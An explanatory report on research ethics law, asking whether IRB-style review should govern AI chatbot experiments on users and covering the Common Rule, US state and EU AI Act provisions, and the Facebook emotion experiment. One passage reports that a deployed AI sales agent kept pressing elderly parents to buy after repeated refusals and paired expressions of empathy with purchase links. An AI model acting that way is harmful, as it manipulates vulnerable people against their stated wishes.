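# Institutional review boards as a template for approving AI behaviors that involve human subjects

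## What is an institutional review board and how does it decide?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that decides whether research on people may go ahead. Universities, hospitals and other research institutions in the United States rely on IRBs to protect the people taking part, whom the regulations call human subjects. Board members read the plan of a study and can change or stop it before anyone takes part, a process called prospective review.

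Companies that make AI chatbots also experiment on people, often without any comparable approval. They try out different personalities on users, measure how well a model can change somebody's mind, and test features meant to bring users back. Whether a review board would be a sensible model for that work depends largely on what boards do, which comes from a short history and one dense regulation.

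### From Nuremberg to the Common Rule

The modern rules go back to the Nuremberg trials after the Second World War, which produced standards for judging physicians and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. *The Nuremberg Code* opens by stating that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential", and it rules out consent obtained by force, fraud or deceit. Read strictly, that would forbid any study that misleads its participants, even harmlessly, and American regulators later adopted a looser standard.

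In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began to record the course of untreated syphilis in 600 Black men, 399 of whom had the disease. According to the CDC's timeline, *U.S. Public Health Service Syphilis Study* (2022), the researchers did not obtain informed consent and told the men they were treating them for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments. The men got free medical exams and meals for taking part. According to Georgia State University Library's *U.S. Public Health Service Syphilis Study at Tuskegee*, the doctors offered no treatment for syphilis even after penicillin became widely available in the 1940s, and the study stopped only when a whistle-blower made it public in 1972.

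Two years later the National Research Act set up a national commission to work out the ethical principles behind research on people. Its members met for four days in February 1976 at the Belmont Conference Center, deliberated monthly over a period of nearly four years, and published the Belmont Report in April 1979. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission named three principles:

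- **Respect for persons.** Researchers should treat people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protect those who are less able to. The demand for informed consent follows from this.
- **Beneficence.** Researchers should do no harm, and should increase possible benefits and reduce possible harms. Hence the weighing of risks against benefits.
- **Justice.** The burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly. The commission pointed out that the Tuskegee researchers used poor rural Black men to study a disease by no means confined to them.

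The commission acknowledged that the principles can conflict with each other, and that a single principle can support opposite conclusions. Respect for prisoners seems to require letting them volunteer for research. But prison may also pressure them into volunteering for research they would refuse outside, in which case respect seems to require keeping researchers away.

In 1991 HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies turned these ideas into a shared regulation, the Common Rule, which covers research that federal agencies conduct or support. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) describes it as virtually unchanged until a large revision in January 2017. Officials call the revised version the 2018 Requirements, although institutions generally did not have to comply until January 21, 2019. In its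 *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, HHS said it was considering another revision that would widen exemptions for some low-risk research and make trivial changes to a study easier to handle. The research ethics association PRIM&R lists the plan as an upcoming proposed rule in its tracker, *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, so the 2018 version still applies.

### Who sits on a board and what it can do

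The Common Rule (45 CFR part 46, subpart A), reprinted in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), requires a board to have at least five members of varying backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science and at least one mainly outside it. At least one must have no personal or immediate-family tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but takes no other part in the review. The board can invite outside specialists, who advise without voting.

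For an ordinary review, a majority of the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favor. A five-member board can therefore approve a study with two votes if only three members attend.

The board may approve a study, require changes as a condition of approval, or reject it. If it rejects a study, it must give written reasons and let the investigator respond. After approval, investigators must get the board's approval before changing the study, unless a change is needed to remove an immediate hazard. They must also promptly report unanticipated problems that put people at risk. The board can send someone to observe the consent process or the research itself, and it must re-examine riskier studies at least once a year. It can suspend or end its approval if investigators break its conditions or if the study has been associated with unexpected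 serious harm.

The institution's officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not. This may be the most demanding provision in the regulation for a company thinking of setting up such a committee, because management could not go ahead with a study without the committee's approval.

### The criteria for approval

Section 46.111 contains the test that a study has to pass. The board must find that all of the following hold.

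1. **The investigators have minimized the risks.** They should use a sound research design that exposes nobody to unnecessary risk, and where possible rely on procedures that the participants would undergo anyway for diagnosis or treatment.
2. **The remaining risks are reasonable** in relation to any benefits for the participants and to the importance of the knowledge that the study may produce.
3. **The selection of participants is equitable.** The board looks at the purpose and setting of the research, and takes particular care over people who are open to coercion or undue influence, such as children, prisoners, people with impaired decision-making capacity, and people with little money or education.
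4. **The investigators will seek informed consent** from each participant or a legal representative, unless the board has waived it.
5. **They will document that consent,** usually with a signed form, unless the board has waived the form.
6. **They will monitor the data for safety,** where appropriate, so that someone notices if participants are coming to harm.
7. **They will protect privacy and keep the data confidential,** again where appropriate.

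If some participants are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, the study must also include additional safeguards for them.

Under the criterion on reasonable risk, board members should count only the risks and benefits of the research itself, and leave out the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". A board reviewing a study of persuasive messages would therefore consider what the messages might do to the few hundred people who read them, but not what a political campaign might later do with the findings. The criteria contain no scoring system. The Belmont commission had admitted that talk of "balancing" risks and benefits is metaphorical and that reviewers can seldom put numbers on either. It asked them instead to be systematic, by separating how likely a harm is from how bad it would be and checking the investigator's estimates against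 known facts.

### Exempt, expedited and full review

Most of these review procedures are meant for studies that carry some real risk, so how many of them apply depends heavily on whether a study counts as minimal risk. HHS defines a study as minimal risk if the harm or discomfort it might cause is no more likely and no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. The definition does not specify whose daily life to use for the comparison, so two boards can interpret it differently.

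Some research is exempt from the regulation, except for the conditions attached to each exemption. The eight exempt categories include ordinary educational practices, many surveys and interviews, some reuse of existing data, and taste tests of food. The regulation does not require any particular person to confirm that a study is exempt. In a few categories, a study is exempt only if a board carries out a limited review. For surveys and simple behavioral studies, that review covers only privacy and confidentiality.

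The exemption closest to chatbot studies covers "benign behavioral interventions". The participants must be adults who agree beforehand, and the investigator must collect the information through their spoken or written responses or by recording them. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect, and the investigator must have no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing. HHS gives playing an online game and solving puzzles in a noisy room as examples. The study must also meet one of three conditions: the investigator records the data so that nobody can readily identify the participants, a leak would not reasonably expose them to legal trouble or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation, or a board conducts the limited review.

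Expedited review is for research that is on a list published by HHS and involves no more than minimal risk, and for minor changes to approved studies. The chair, or one or more experienced members whom the chair picks, can do this review without a meeting. They can do everything the full board can do except reject the study. These studies also don't need yearly review unless the board decides otherwise. The full board reviews everything else at a meeting.

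### Consent, and when a board can do without it

Informed consent begins with a short presentation of the facts most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. The investigator must then explain that the study is research, what its purpose is, how long it takes and what will happen. The investigator must also describe foreseeable risks and discomforts, expected benefits, any alternative treatments that might be better for the participant, and how far records will stay confidential. Participants must be told whom to contact with questions, whether later studies might use their data, and that they can refuse or leave without penalty. If the risk is more than minimal, they must also be told whether compensation or medical treatment is available for injuries. The investigator must explain all of this in language participants can understand. A consent form may not ask people to give up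 their legal rights.

A board can waive consent, in whole or in part, if it finds and documents that:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk;
- the investigators could not practicably carry it out without the waiver;
- if they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without it in that form;
- the waiver will not harm the participants' rights and welfare;
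- whenever appropriate, the participants will get further relevant information afterwards.

The last condition is the regulatory basis for debriefing, in which researchers explain after a study what they withheld. Debriefing matters most in experiments that would fail if people knew their purpose. The Belmont Report sets stricter conditions for concealment. It must be truly necessary to the research and hide no risks that are more than minimal, and there must be an adequate plan for debriefing where appropriate. Researchers must also answer direct questions truthfully. The report warns reviewers to distinguish cases in which disclosure would ruin the research from those in which it "would simply inconvenience the investigator". The word "practicably" in the regulation leaves this distinction rather unclear.

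Under the exemption for benign interventions, a study that deceives participants stays exempt only if they agree in advance to take part knowing that the researchers will keep them unaware of, or mislead them about, its nature or purposes. Otherwise it needs review.

### A chatbot study goes through the procedure

Suppose a university psychologist with a federal grant wants to know whether people trust budgeting advice more when it comes from a friendly chatbot. The study is invented, but the steps follow the regulation. The psychologist recruits 400 adults online. Each answers a few survey questions about spending, chats with a chatbot for ten minutes about a weekly food budget, and rates the advice. Half, chosen at random, get a chatbot with a warm persona, and the other half get a plain one. A persona is the tone, warmth and manner that a chatbot's maker gives it, by default or as an option.

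The psychologist first has to establish that the Common Rule applies. The study is research because it is a systematic investigation meant to yield a general finding about people and chatbots. The participants are human subjects because the psychologist manipulates their surroundings for research purposes and studies what they type in response.

The next question is whether the study is exempt. A plain survey might have qualified under the survey category, but the chat is an intervention, so the study has to fit the category for benign interventions. It seems to fit well, because the participants are adults who have agreed to take part, and a ten-minute chat about grocery prices should cause no lasting harm. But someone may well tell the chatbot where they work and how much they owe. The psychologist could then readily identify that person from the transcript, and a leak could hurt their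 finances or reputation. The study therefore needs a limited review, in which one experienced board member checks the privacy arrangements and perhaps asks for software that strips names from the transcripts before anyone reads them. The study can then start.

The psychologist now wants to tell participants that the adviser is a human being, which is deception. The study would still be exempt if participants agreed beforehand to be misled, but the psychologist fears that warning them would make them suspicious. The study therefore goes to expedited review, provided it falls into a category on the HHS list and the reviewer agrees that the risk is minimal.

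The reviewer would first ask whether the lie is necessary. If the study compares a warm manner with a plain one, it probably isn't, and the reviewer can make approval depend on dropping it. If the psychologist wants to learn how people treat advice they believe to be human, the study cannot work without the lie, and the reviewer considers the conditions for changing the consent procedure. A board that only alters the usual elements of consent must leave the general requirements in place, including the duty to give people the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part. A reasonable person might well want to know that the adviser is a machine. A full waiver would remove that duty, but it would also remove the requirement to get consent at all. The reviewer would have to decide which course is defensible and write down the findings that support it.

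The other criteria take less time. The reviewer might ask for a button that ends the chat, and might object if the psychologist planned to recruit from a debt counseling service because its clients were easy to reach. The reviewer might accept a tick box in place of a signature, since the risk is minimal and people don't normally sign a form before a conversation about groceries. A debriefing page after the last question would explain that the adviser was software and had two versions. The reviewer could also ask that people be allowed to withdraw their answers at that point.

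A third version of the study, in which people in treatment for depression talk to the warm chatbot every day for a month, would go to the full board because it is hard to be confident that this carries only the risks of daily life. The board might invite a clinician to advise it, and it would want to know who reads the transcripts, how often, and what happens when a participant mentions suicide. It could ask for a report after the first 20 people. If the supplier replaced the underlying model halfway through, the psychologist would have to bring that change to the board before continuing, unless the old model was an immediate hazard. An expedited reviewer can approve a minor change, but the regulation has no test for whether a new model counts as minor.

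### Where research ends and product testing begins

The chatbot's maker could run almost the same comparison on its own users. It would call this an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares their behavior. Instead of asking people to rate the advice, it might look at an engagement metric, a measure of use such as the share of users who return the next day.

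The Belmont Report distinguishes research from practice. Practice means interventions designed solely to enhance the well-being of an individual patient or client, with a reasonable expectation of success. Research is designed to test a hypothesis, draw conclusions and so contribute to generalizable knowledge, meaning findings that hold beyond the case at hand. A doctor who tries something new on one patient is not doing research merely because the treatment is untested, although the report recommends that radically new procedures be formally studied soon. An activity that combines practice with any element of research should be reviewed.

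Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, call this a "segregation model", in which research and practice exclude each other. The model was built for medicine, and an A/B test doesn't fit either category well. Like the psychologist's experiment, it has a hypothesis, random assignment and a conclusion. But if the company only wants to know which version of its product to ship, it can argue that it is not seeking generalizable knowledge. The test is not practice in the commission's sense either, because the company chooses a persona partly to bring the user back, not solely for the user's good.

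The commission saw roughly this gap. In a footnote, it declined to set policy on "social experimentation", whose problems it thought might differ substantially from those of biomedical and behavioral research, and left the matter to a successor body. The Common Rule still defines research by its purpose. It exempts taste tests and "consumer acceptance studies" of food, which suggests that consumer testing can count as research, since the exemption would otherwise be unnecessary. It has no such provision for chatbots. A product team's A/B test meets the definition of research if the team wants to learn how people in general respond to a warm chatbot, but probably does not if the team only wants to choose a version to release, even though users have exactly the same conversations in both cases.

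## Who has to approve an AI company's experiments on its users today?

In the United States, an AI company usually needs no outside approval to experiment on its users. A product team studying how people in general respond to a warm chatbot is doing research as the Common Rule defines it, but the rule doesn't require a board's approval if the federal government has no part in the work. A few other laws do require advance approval, though each covers fewer tests than its wording first suggests. Companies also sometimes arrange a review voluntarily.

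### Two definitions and a federal link

The Common Rule applies to an activity only if it is research, involves a human subject and has a connection to a federal agency.

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) count testing and evaluation as research if the aim is generalizable knowledge. They exclude four kinds of activity: journalism and scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, information gathering for criminal justice, and authorized national security operations. Product testing is not among them, so a company that wants its A/B test excluded can argue only that the test does not aim to produce generalizable knowledge.

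A person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information through an intervention or interaction with them and studies it, or obtains or uses private information that identifies them. Removing names affects only the second condition. Randomly assigning users to a warm or a plain persona for research is an intervention, so they are human subjects even if the researcher never learns who they are. If the researcher only reads old chat logs and could not readily work out who wrote them, the study has no human subjects.

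That last result is doubtful for chatbots, because people mention their jobs, towns and illnesses in conversation. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators question the current definition of identifiability now that AI makes it easier to re-identify people. It also asks, without answering, whether the Common Rule adequately protects people whose identifiable private information researchers use to develop AI applications.

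The Social Security Administration's *To what does this policy apply?* and other agencies' parallel regulations limit the Common Rule to research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation" by a federal department or agency. The agency must also have taken formal action to apply the policy to that research, so the Federal Trade Commission's general authority over a chatbot company does not bring the company's experiments under the rule.

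In practice, the rule applies as a condition of federal funding. An institution that wants federal support for research on people gives a written assurance that it will comply, then certifies that a board has approved the study, unless the study is exempt. Covered research may not start before the agency has that certification. A company without federal support has to do neither. The rule also covers only the supported research, not the whole company, so a defense contract for translation software would not require the company to get board approval for its persona tests.

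### The same persona test, run three ways

Researchers could repeat the psychologist's comparison of warm and plain budgeting chatbots on a larger scale, randomly assigning 20,000 adults to one persona or the other for two weeks, then comparing how often they come back and how far they follow the advice. In every version of this example, the aim would be to publish a general finding about warmth and trust, so the test would clearly count as research.

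**A university runs it with a federal grant.** The study must be exempt or have a board's approval before it starts. The exemption for benign behavioral interventions is harder to use here than in the ten-minute version. According to an advisory document from the Department of Health and Human Services (2017), the requirement to be brief applies only to the intervention, not to the data collection. A ten-minute chat followed by two months of surveys could therefore qualify, but it is doubtful that two weeks of chatting would.

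The participants would also have to agree beforehand. A worked example circulated at the University of California, Santa Barbara closely resembles an ordinary A/B test. Researchers randomly assign customers to one of two common tipping policies, with or without suggested amounts, and then survey them. The customers do not know what the study is about, but it counts as exempt because they know that they are in a study and that it involves deception, and they agree to take part. Ordinary chatbot users in an A/B test do not know that they are in a study or whether it involves deception. The university could still run its test on users who do not know about it, but only if a board waived consent.

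The Common Rule does not apply when a company runs an experiment alone and with its own money. The rule does not require the company to have a board review the experiment, use a consent form or provide a debriefing page, even if the experiment involves 20 million users. The company may also publish the results.

When a company runs an experiment with a university partner, who has to approve it depends on who funds the work and who does what. Under guidance the Department of Health and Human Services issued in 2008, an institution, which can be a company, is "engaged" in research if its staff, for the project, obtain data by intervening or interacting with the subjects, identifiable private information about them, or their consent. An institution that receives the federal award for the research is engaged even if another institution does all the work with people.

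If a grant from the department pays for the professor's study and company engineers assign the personas, both institutions are engaged in the research. Both then need an assurance and an approval, although they can rely on the same board. The guidance makes an exception for firms that only sell a service, such as transcribing interviews, but not for an institution whose staff administer the intervention being tested. The company's engineers do this when they serve the warm persona to half the users.

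When a company works with a university professor without federal funding, the Common Rule doesn't apply and only the university's own policy remains. Many universities review all research by their staff. But if the company runs the experiment alone and then sends the professor data without names, the professor has not intervened in anyone's life and has no identifiable information. The university's board may then conclude that it has nothing to review, as Cornell's did when a professor there worked on Facebook's emotion experiment. A partnership can therefore add a full review or none, depending on the order in which the partners do their work.

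### Maryland and New York

The Common Rule does not override state laws that give research subjects more protection, and Maryland's law goes further than most. House Bill 917, in force since October 1, 2002, forbids research on human subjects unless it follows the federal regulations, regardless of who funds it. In a letter approving the bill, the Maryland Attorney General (2002) said it filled a gap identified by a federal bioethics commission, which had warned the year before that an unknown amount of privately funded research was completely unregulated.

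This law requires approval in advance, but with the same limits as the federal rule. The statutory text in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* uses the federal definitions of "research" and "human subject", so the law doesn't cover a test that only helps a company choose which version to ship. It also keeps the federal exemptions. The Attorney General added that anyone relying on an exemption needs a reasonable process for deciding whether it applies, and quoted federal advice that investigators should not make that decision about their own studies.

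On the plain words of Maryland's law, the company needs a board to approve the second version of the persona test and to waive consent. The test is research because the company wants to publish a general finding, and the benign-intervention exemption is unavailable because users have not agreed beforehand. The Maryland Attorney General describes the law as applying to research conducted in Maryland, so the company's main way to avoid the requirement is to say that it conducts its research in San Francisco, even if some of the users are in Baltimore.

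In 2014, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, two law professors at the University of Maryland, sent the state's Attorney General a ten-page letter accusing Facebook and the dating site OkCupid of "blatant violation of Maryland law", MediaPost reported. OkCupid had deliberately misled users about how compatible they were with potential dates. The Attorney General, Doug Gansler, said his office would review the allegations, according to CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies*. The letter is not known to have led to a court ruling on whether the law applies to a technology company's tests.

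Enforcement depends on that one office. It can ask a court to stop unlawful research, but the enforcement section in Justia's *Maryland Health* bars it from duplicating a federal investigation, and from suing if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is unwarranted. Maryland also goes beyond the Common Rule by letting anyone ask to see a board's minutes, which the board must hand over after removing confidential or privileged parts. A company that ran its own board under this law would have to show outsiders part of how it reached its decisions.

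New York defines a human subject differently. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 2441*, it is anyone who may be exposed to physical, psychological or social injury by participating in "research, development, or related activity" that departs from accepted methods of meeting the person's needs or adds to the ordinary risks of daily life. The definitions do not mention generalizable knowledge, so a company could not avoid the law just by saying that it wanted to improve its product. It would have to argue about risk instead, which seems a better basis for the decision.

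The same section limits human research to a physical or psychological intervention "upon the body of the subject", which makes the law hard to apply to chatbots. It is unclear what counts as a psychological intervention upon the body, but a conversation about groceries probably doesn't. NYC Health + Hospitals' *Human Subject Research Protections Program Policies and Procedures* (2020) takes the law to cover all human subject research in New York without federal funding. That is a cautious reading by a public hospital system, whose research mostly involves the body, so it is of little help in deciding whether the law covers a software company's experiments.

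According to the New York State Senate's *Human research review committees* (2014), every public or private institution that conducts human research must set up a committee of at least five people approved by the state health commissioner. The committee reviews research at the start and while it continues. Only a licensed health professional, or someone else the committee considers competent, may carry out the research. Studies that fall under the federal rules and comply with them are exempt.

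### Devices, deceptive practices and companion chatbots

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also requires approval in advance, regardless of who funds the research. Under its investigational device rules (21 CFR part 812), a company generally needs an IRB's approval before it tests an unapproved medical device on people. If the device poses a significant risk, the FDA must also approve the plan. A federally funded trial of such a device may have to satisfy both the FDA's rules and the Common Rule. In September 2022, the FDA proposed bringing the two sets of rules closer together, but it had not finalized the change by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

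Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A company therefore needs a review board's approval to test a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but not to test a general assistant for which it makes no medical claims, even if thousands of depressed people talk to that assistant every night. Consumer preference testing is also exempt if it is not meant to determine safety or effectiveness and does not put subjects at risk. The maker of a therapy chatbot might claim this exemption for a persona test, but the claim would be weak if, as seems likely, a therapist's warmth affects whether the therapy works.

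The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has much wider reach, but it does not approve experiments in advance. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. An experiment could meet either description, for instance if a company told half its users that a sales bot was a human adviser. The FTC would normally learn of it afterwards, from a complaint or a news story. The FTC can also demand information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's maker, to explain, among other things, how they test companion chatbots for harm to children.

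State chatbot laws also regulate the product rather than experiments on its users. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York's companion law, which took effect in November 2025, imposes similar duties on disclosure and self-harm. Washington (House Bill 2225) and Oregon (Senate Bill 1546) passed similar laws in 2026. Washington's law also restricts manipulative techniques for keeping minors in an emotional relationship with a chatbot.

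None of these four laws requires a company to submit an experiment to a review board. But they rule out some experiments, because every version in an A/B test has to obey them. A company cannot randomly withhold the suicide protocol from half its California users to see whether they chat for longer. It also cannot tell them the psychologist's lie about a human adviser, at least on a companion chatbot. It may still compare any number of lawful personas, including ones that differ greatly in how dependent they make people.

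### The EU's procedure for tests in the real world

The EU comes closest to requiring AI companies to get the kind of approval a review board gives, but the relevant part of its AI Act will apply to few chatbot tests.

Under Article 60 of the EU AI Act, a provider that wants to test a high-risk AI system on people in real conditions before putting it on the market must submit a testing plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where the test will take place. The authority must approve both the test and the plan. If it does not reply within 30 days, both count as approved, unless national law does not allow tacit approval. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to six more. The provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions and decisions. Any ethical review required by other EU or national law still applies.

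Article 61 adds informed consent. Before taking part, people must receive clear information about the purpose and length of the test, their right to refuse or leave without giving a reason, and how to ask for a decision the system makes about them to be reversed. The provider must date and document the consent and give each participant a copy. Some law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement. Most of this resembles the Common Rule, except that a public authority takes the place of the committee.

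High-risk systems, however, are mainly those built for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, border control and policing. The list includes systems meant to influence how people vote, so a company might need approval to test a political persuasion tool on the public. Testing a flirtatious companion would not need approval, because general chatbots with a friendly manner are not on the list. Article 60 also concerns testing before release, so it does not fit the usual A/B test, in which a company varies a product that people already use.

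Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to chatbots of every kind but sets up no approval procedure. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behavior by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way. A company has to judge for itself beforehand whether a test is prohibited, even though it may be running the test to find out whether an experimental persona is likely to cause significant harm.

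The bans in Article 5 began to apply in February 2025. The EU's 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, left the ban on manipulation in force and delayed the duties on high-risk systems. Those duties now start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter of the Act, which the original timetable set to start on August 2, 2026. An ordinary persona test needs no approval under Article 60 on any of these dates.

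### What companies do voluntarily

The easiest substitute for consent is a clause in the terms of service. Facebook and OkCupid both said that users had agreed to research by accepting their terms, according to Henry in Drexel University's *Leslie Meltzer Henry Calls for Regulatory Safeguards to Protect Social Media Users*. Such a clause may help a company defend itself against a claim that it misused data. But it bears little resemblance to informed consent, because it describes no particular study and people who decline a chatbot's terms can't use the chatbot.

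A company can also pay an independent IRB, such as WCG or Advarra, to review its studies. The federal rules allow an institution to rely on an IRB that it does not operate. These boards know the criteria and have no stake in a chatbot's growth, but they do have an interest in keeping clients. The greater weakness is that, when review is voluntary, the company chooses which studies to submit. The Common Rule's ban on overruling a board also does not apply, so the company can go ahead with a study the board did not approve, unless it has promised to follow the board's decision.

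Some companies bring in a university. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a 2025 trial of how using ChatGPT for four weeks affected about 1,000 people, and the researchers reported IRB approval. Others rely on their own specialists. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Google's Jigsaw unit and the research firm Gemic of 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The researchers visited people at home and at work, and some participants shared very personal information. One credited a chatbot with helping her leave a religious cult, and another was coping with a new medical diagnosis.

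Participants gave written consent when they joined and confirmed it before the research began. Beacock and colleagues write that "experts in human subjects research, ethics, law, and privacy" reviewed and approved the plan. They do not name a board or say whether these experts worked for Google, whether any of them was independent of the project, or what would have happened if they had objected. The care taken over consent and pseudonyms suggests a serious process. It may even have been stricter than the law would require of a university, since many interview studies are exempt. But the description is too vague to show whether the review was rigorous or informal.

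Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, tested whether the scores a language model gives a sales conversation predict whether the customer pays. They studied a large Chinese matchmaking platform where parents look for partners for their adult children. The company had deployed an AI agent to sell the parents premium memberships at 469 to 1,688 yuan. The main analysis covered 60 conversations between parents and human sales staff, 25 of which ended in a sale.

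No IRB reviewed the study, and the paper lists this as a limitation. The researchers note that the study might have been exempt under American rules because they used old transcripts without names and did not intervene with users. They concede that blanket acceptance of terms of service is not informed consent to research publication, and that research on elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional pressure deserves closer ethical scrutiny. They recommend formal review before any future A/B test.

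Chen and colleagues' claim to a likely exemption is reasonable, but it leaves out how the AI agent treated parents, which is more troubling. They examined ten conversations picked for high engagement. In six, a parent rejected the sales pitch at least three times while the agent kept pushing. In seven, the agent expressed empathy and immediately followed it with a purchase link. Reading the transcripts afterwards was harmless. The deployment that produced them was business, so research rules of the American kind would not have required a board to review it.

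### Is deploying a chatbot already an experiment?

Some critics would require review of deployment itself. They consider releasing a chatbot and learning from what its users do to be research on people, even if no one assigns the users to experimental groups.

Linnet Taylor, who works on data governance at Tilburg University, argues in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology) that software companies' habit of keeping products in "continual beta" instead of issuing finished releases gives them laboratory populations whose behavior they can watch in real time. Older examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps. Taylor considers generative AI an extreme case because it has no formal mechanism for considering potential harms and because people often cannot tell that they are part of a test. Taylor proposes that regulators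 start by widening the definition of experimentation to include such data-driven testing.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has pointed out that an academic who wants general information about the behavior of even ten people has to go to an IRB, while OpenAI was gathering detailed personal data from over 100 million users with no such oversight. Miller argued that the company was also seeking generalizable knowledge, including model parameters and insights into machine learning and human behavior. If it had ever received federal research money, it might therefore be in breach of the Common Rule.

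The argument about federal money is the weakest, since a grant brings only the research it pays for under the federal rules. The argument about parameters is stronger than it sounds, because training on conversations extracts patterns that hold for new users, and the federal definition of research does not require anyone to publish the result. But the definition depends on what an investigation is designed to contribute to, and a company can answer that it trains a model to improve it, which does not require anyone to learn anything about people.

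Opponents reply that a definition this wide would cover ordinary business. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* objected that, under Grimmelmann's reading of Maryland law, companies in all sorts of industries would risk breaking the law with very basic experiments and product changes. A supermarket that moves the bread and watches sales is also learning from its customers. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study and Fail to Study Their Customers* uses the broader term "learning activities" for the many ways companies study people, only some of which meet the traditional definition of human subjects research.

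The objection has more force against Taylor and Miller than against Grimmelmann. *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) concerns scientific experiments that companies run without consent or institutional oversight, and Maryland's borrowed definition already excludes a test that only settles which version to sell. If deployment itself counted as research, there would be no comparable limit, and a board would have to consider every update to a product with hundreds of millions of users. New York's statute suggests that the field could be narrowed without asking about motives, by starting with whether an activity adds to the ordinary risks of daily life. Moving the bread does not add to those risks, but a chatbot that keeps trying to sell to an elderly parent after three refusals might.

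Even so, a research board would be a poor fit for some of Taylor's concerns. The essay's examples of damage include students who cheat on exams, lawyers who file briefs with invented citations, and a public that loses its sense of what is true. An IRB's job is to protect the people in a study, but much of this harm falls on people who never used the chatbot, such as the judge who has to read the brief.

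## What did the dispute over Facebook's emotion experiment settle?

In June 2014, Facebook and two academics published an experiment on the emotions of Facebook's users, who did not know they were taking part. It became the standard example of a company experimenting on people without outside approval. The dispute that followed settled only that the Common Rule had not required Facebook to seek a review board's approval. People still disagree about whether it should have done so anyway, and there is a serious argument that condemning such experiments leaves users worse off.

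### One week in January 2012

Facebook's News Feed uses an algorithm to select which of their friends' posts people see, because friends usually write more than anyone can read. Facebook constantly tests changes to this algorithm. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported one such test, which ran from January 11 to 18, 2012, on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student.

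The researchers wanted to know whether emotions can spread between people who are not in direct contact. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of positive or negative words. Facebook hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user's ID. A hidden post could still appear on another viewing, and it always stayed on the friend's own page. For two control groups, Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. The software also counted the emotional words in users' later posts, so the researchers did not read any posts.

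People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote, or roughly one fewer every 25 posts, since the average post in the study had about 40 words. They also used four more negative words per 10,000. People who saw fewer negative posts used seven fewer negative words and six more positive ones per 10,000. The largest of these differences was 0.02 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped almost entirely. Kramer and colleagues answered that even the smallest effect would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook in early 2013.

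Counting words is a crude way to measure mood, since someone whose friends seem gloomy may tactfully hold back good news. The tiny average effect also doesn't show how the people most at risk were affected. Anyone who used Facebook in English could end up in the experiment, and a few depressed users could have had a bad week without changing the average much.

The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words than their control group, while those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3% fewer. The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging, so Facebook had a commercial as well as a scientific interest in the answer.

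### Cornell, the journal and OkCupid

Cornell's IRB decided that the project did not fall under its program for protecting human subjects, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. According to the paper, all three researchers designed the study, but only Kramer ran it and analyzed the data. Under the federal guidance, helping to design a study does not make an institution "engaged" in research, so Cornell's decision was defensible. Still, two of its researchers had helped plan an experiment that its board would probably have had to review if they had run it themselves.

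*The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) reports that Grimmelmann calls such arrangements "IRB laundering". The phrase describes the result well, but it suggests that the academics meant to avoid review, which the published record doesn't establish.

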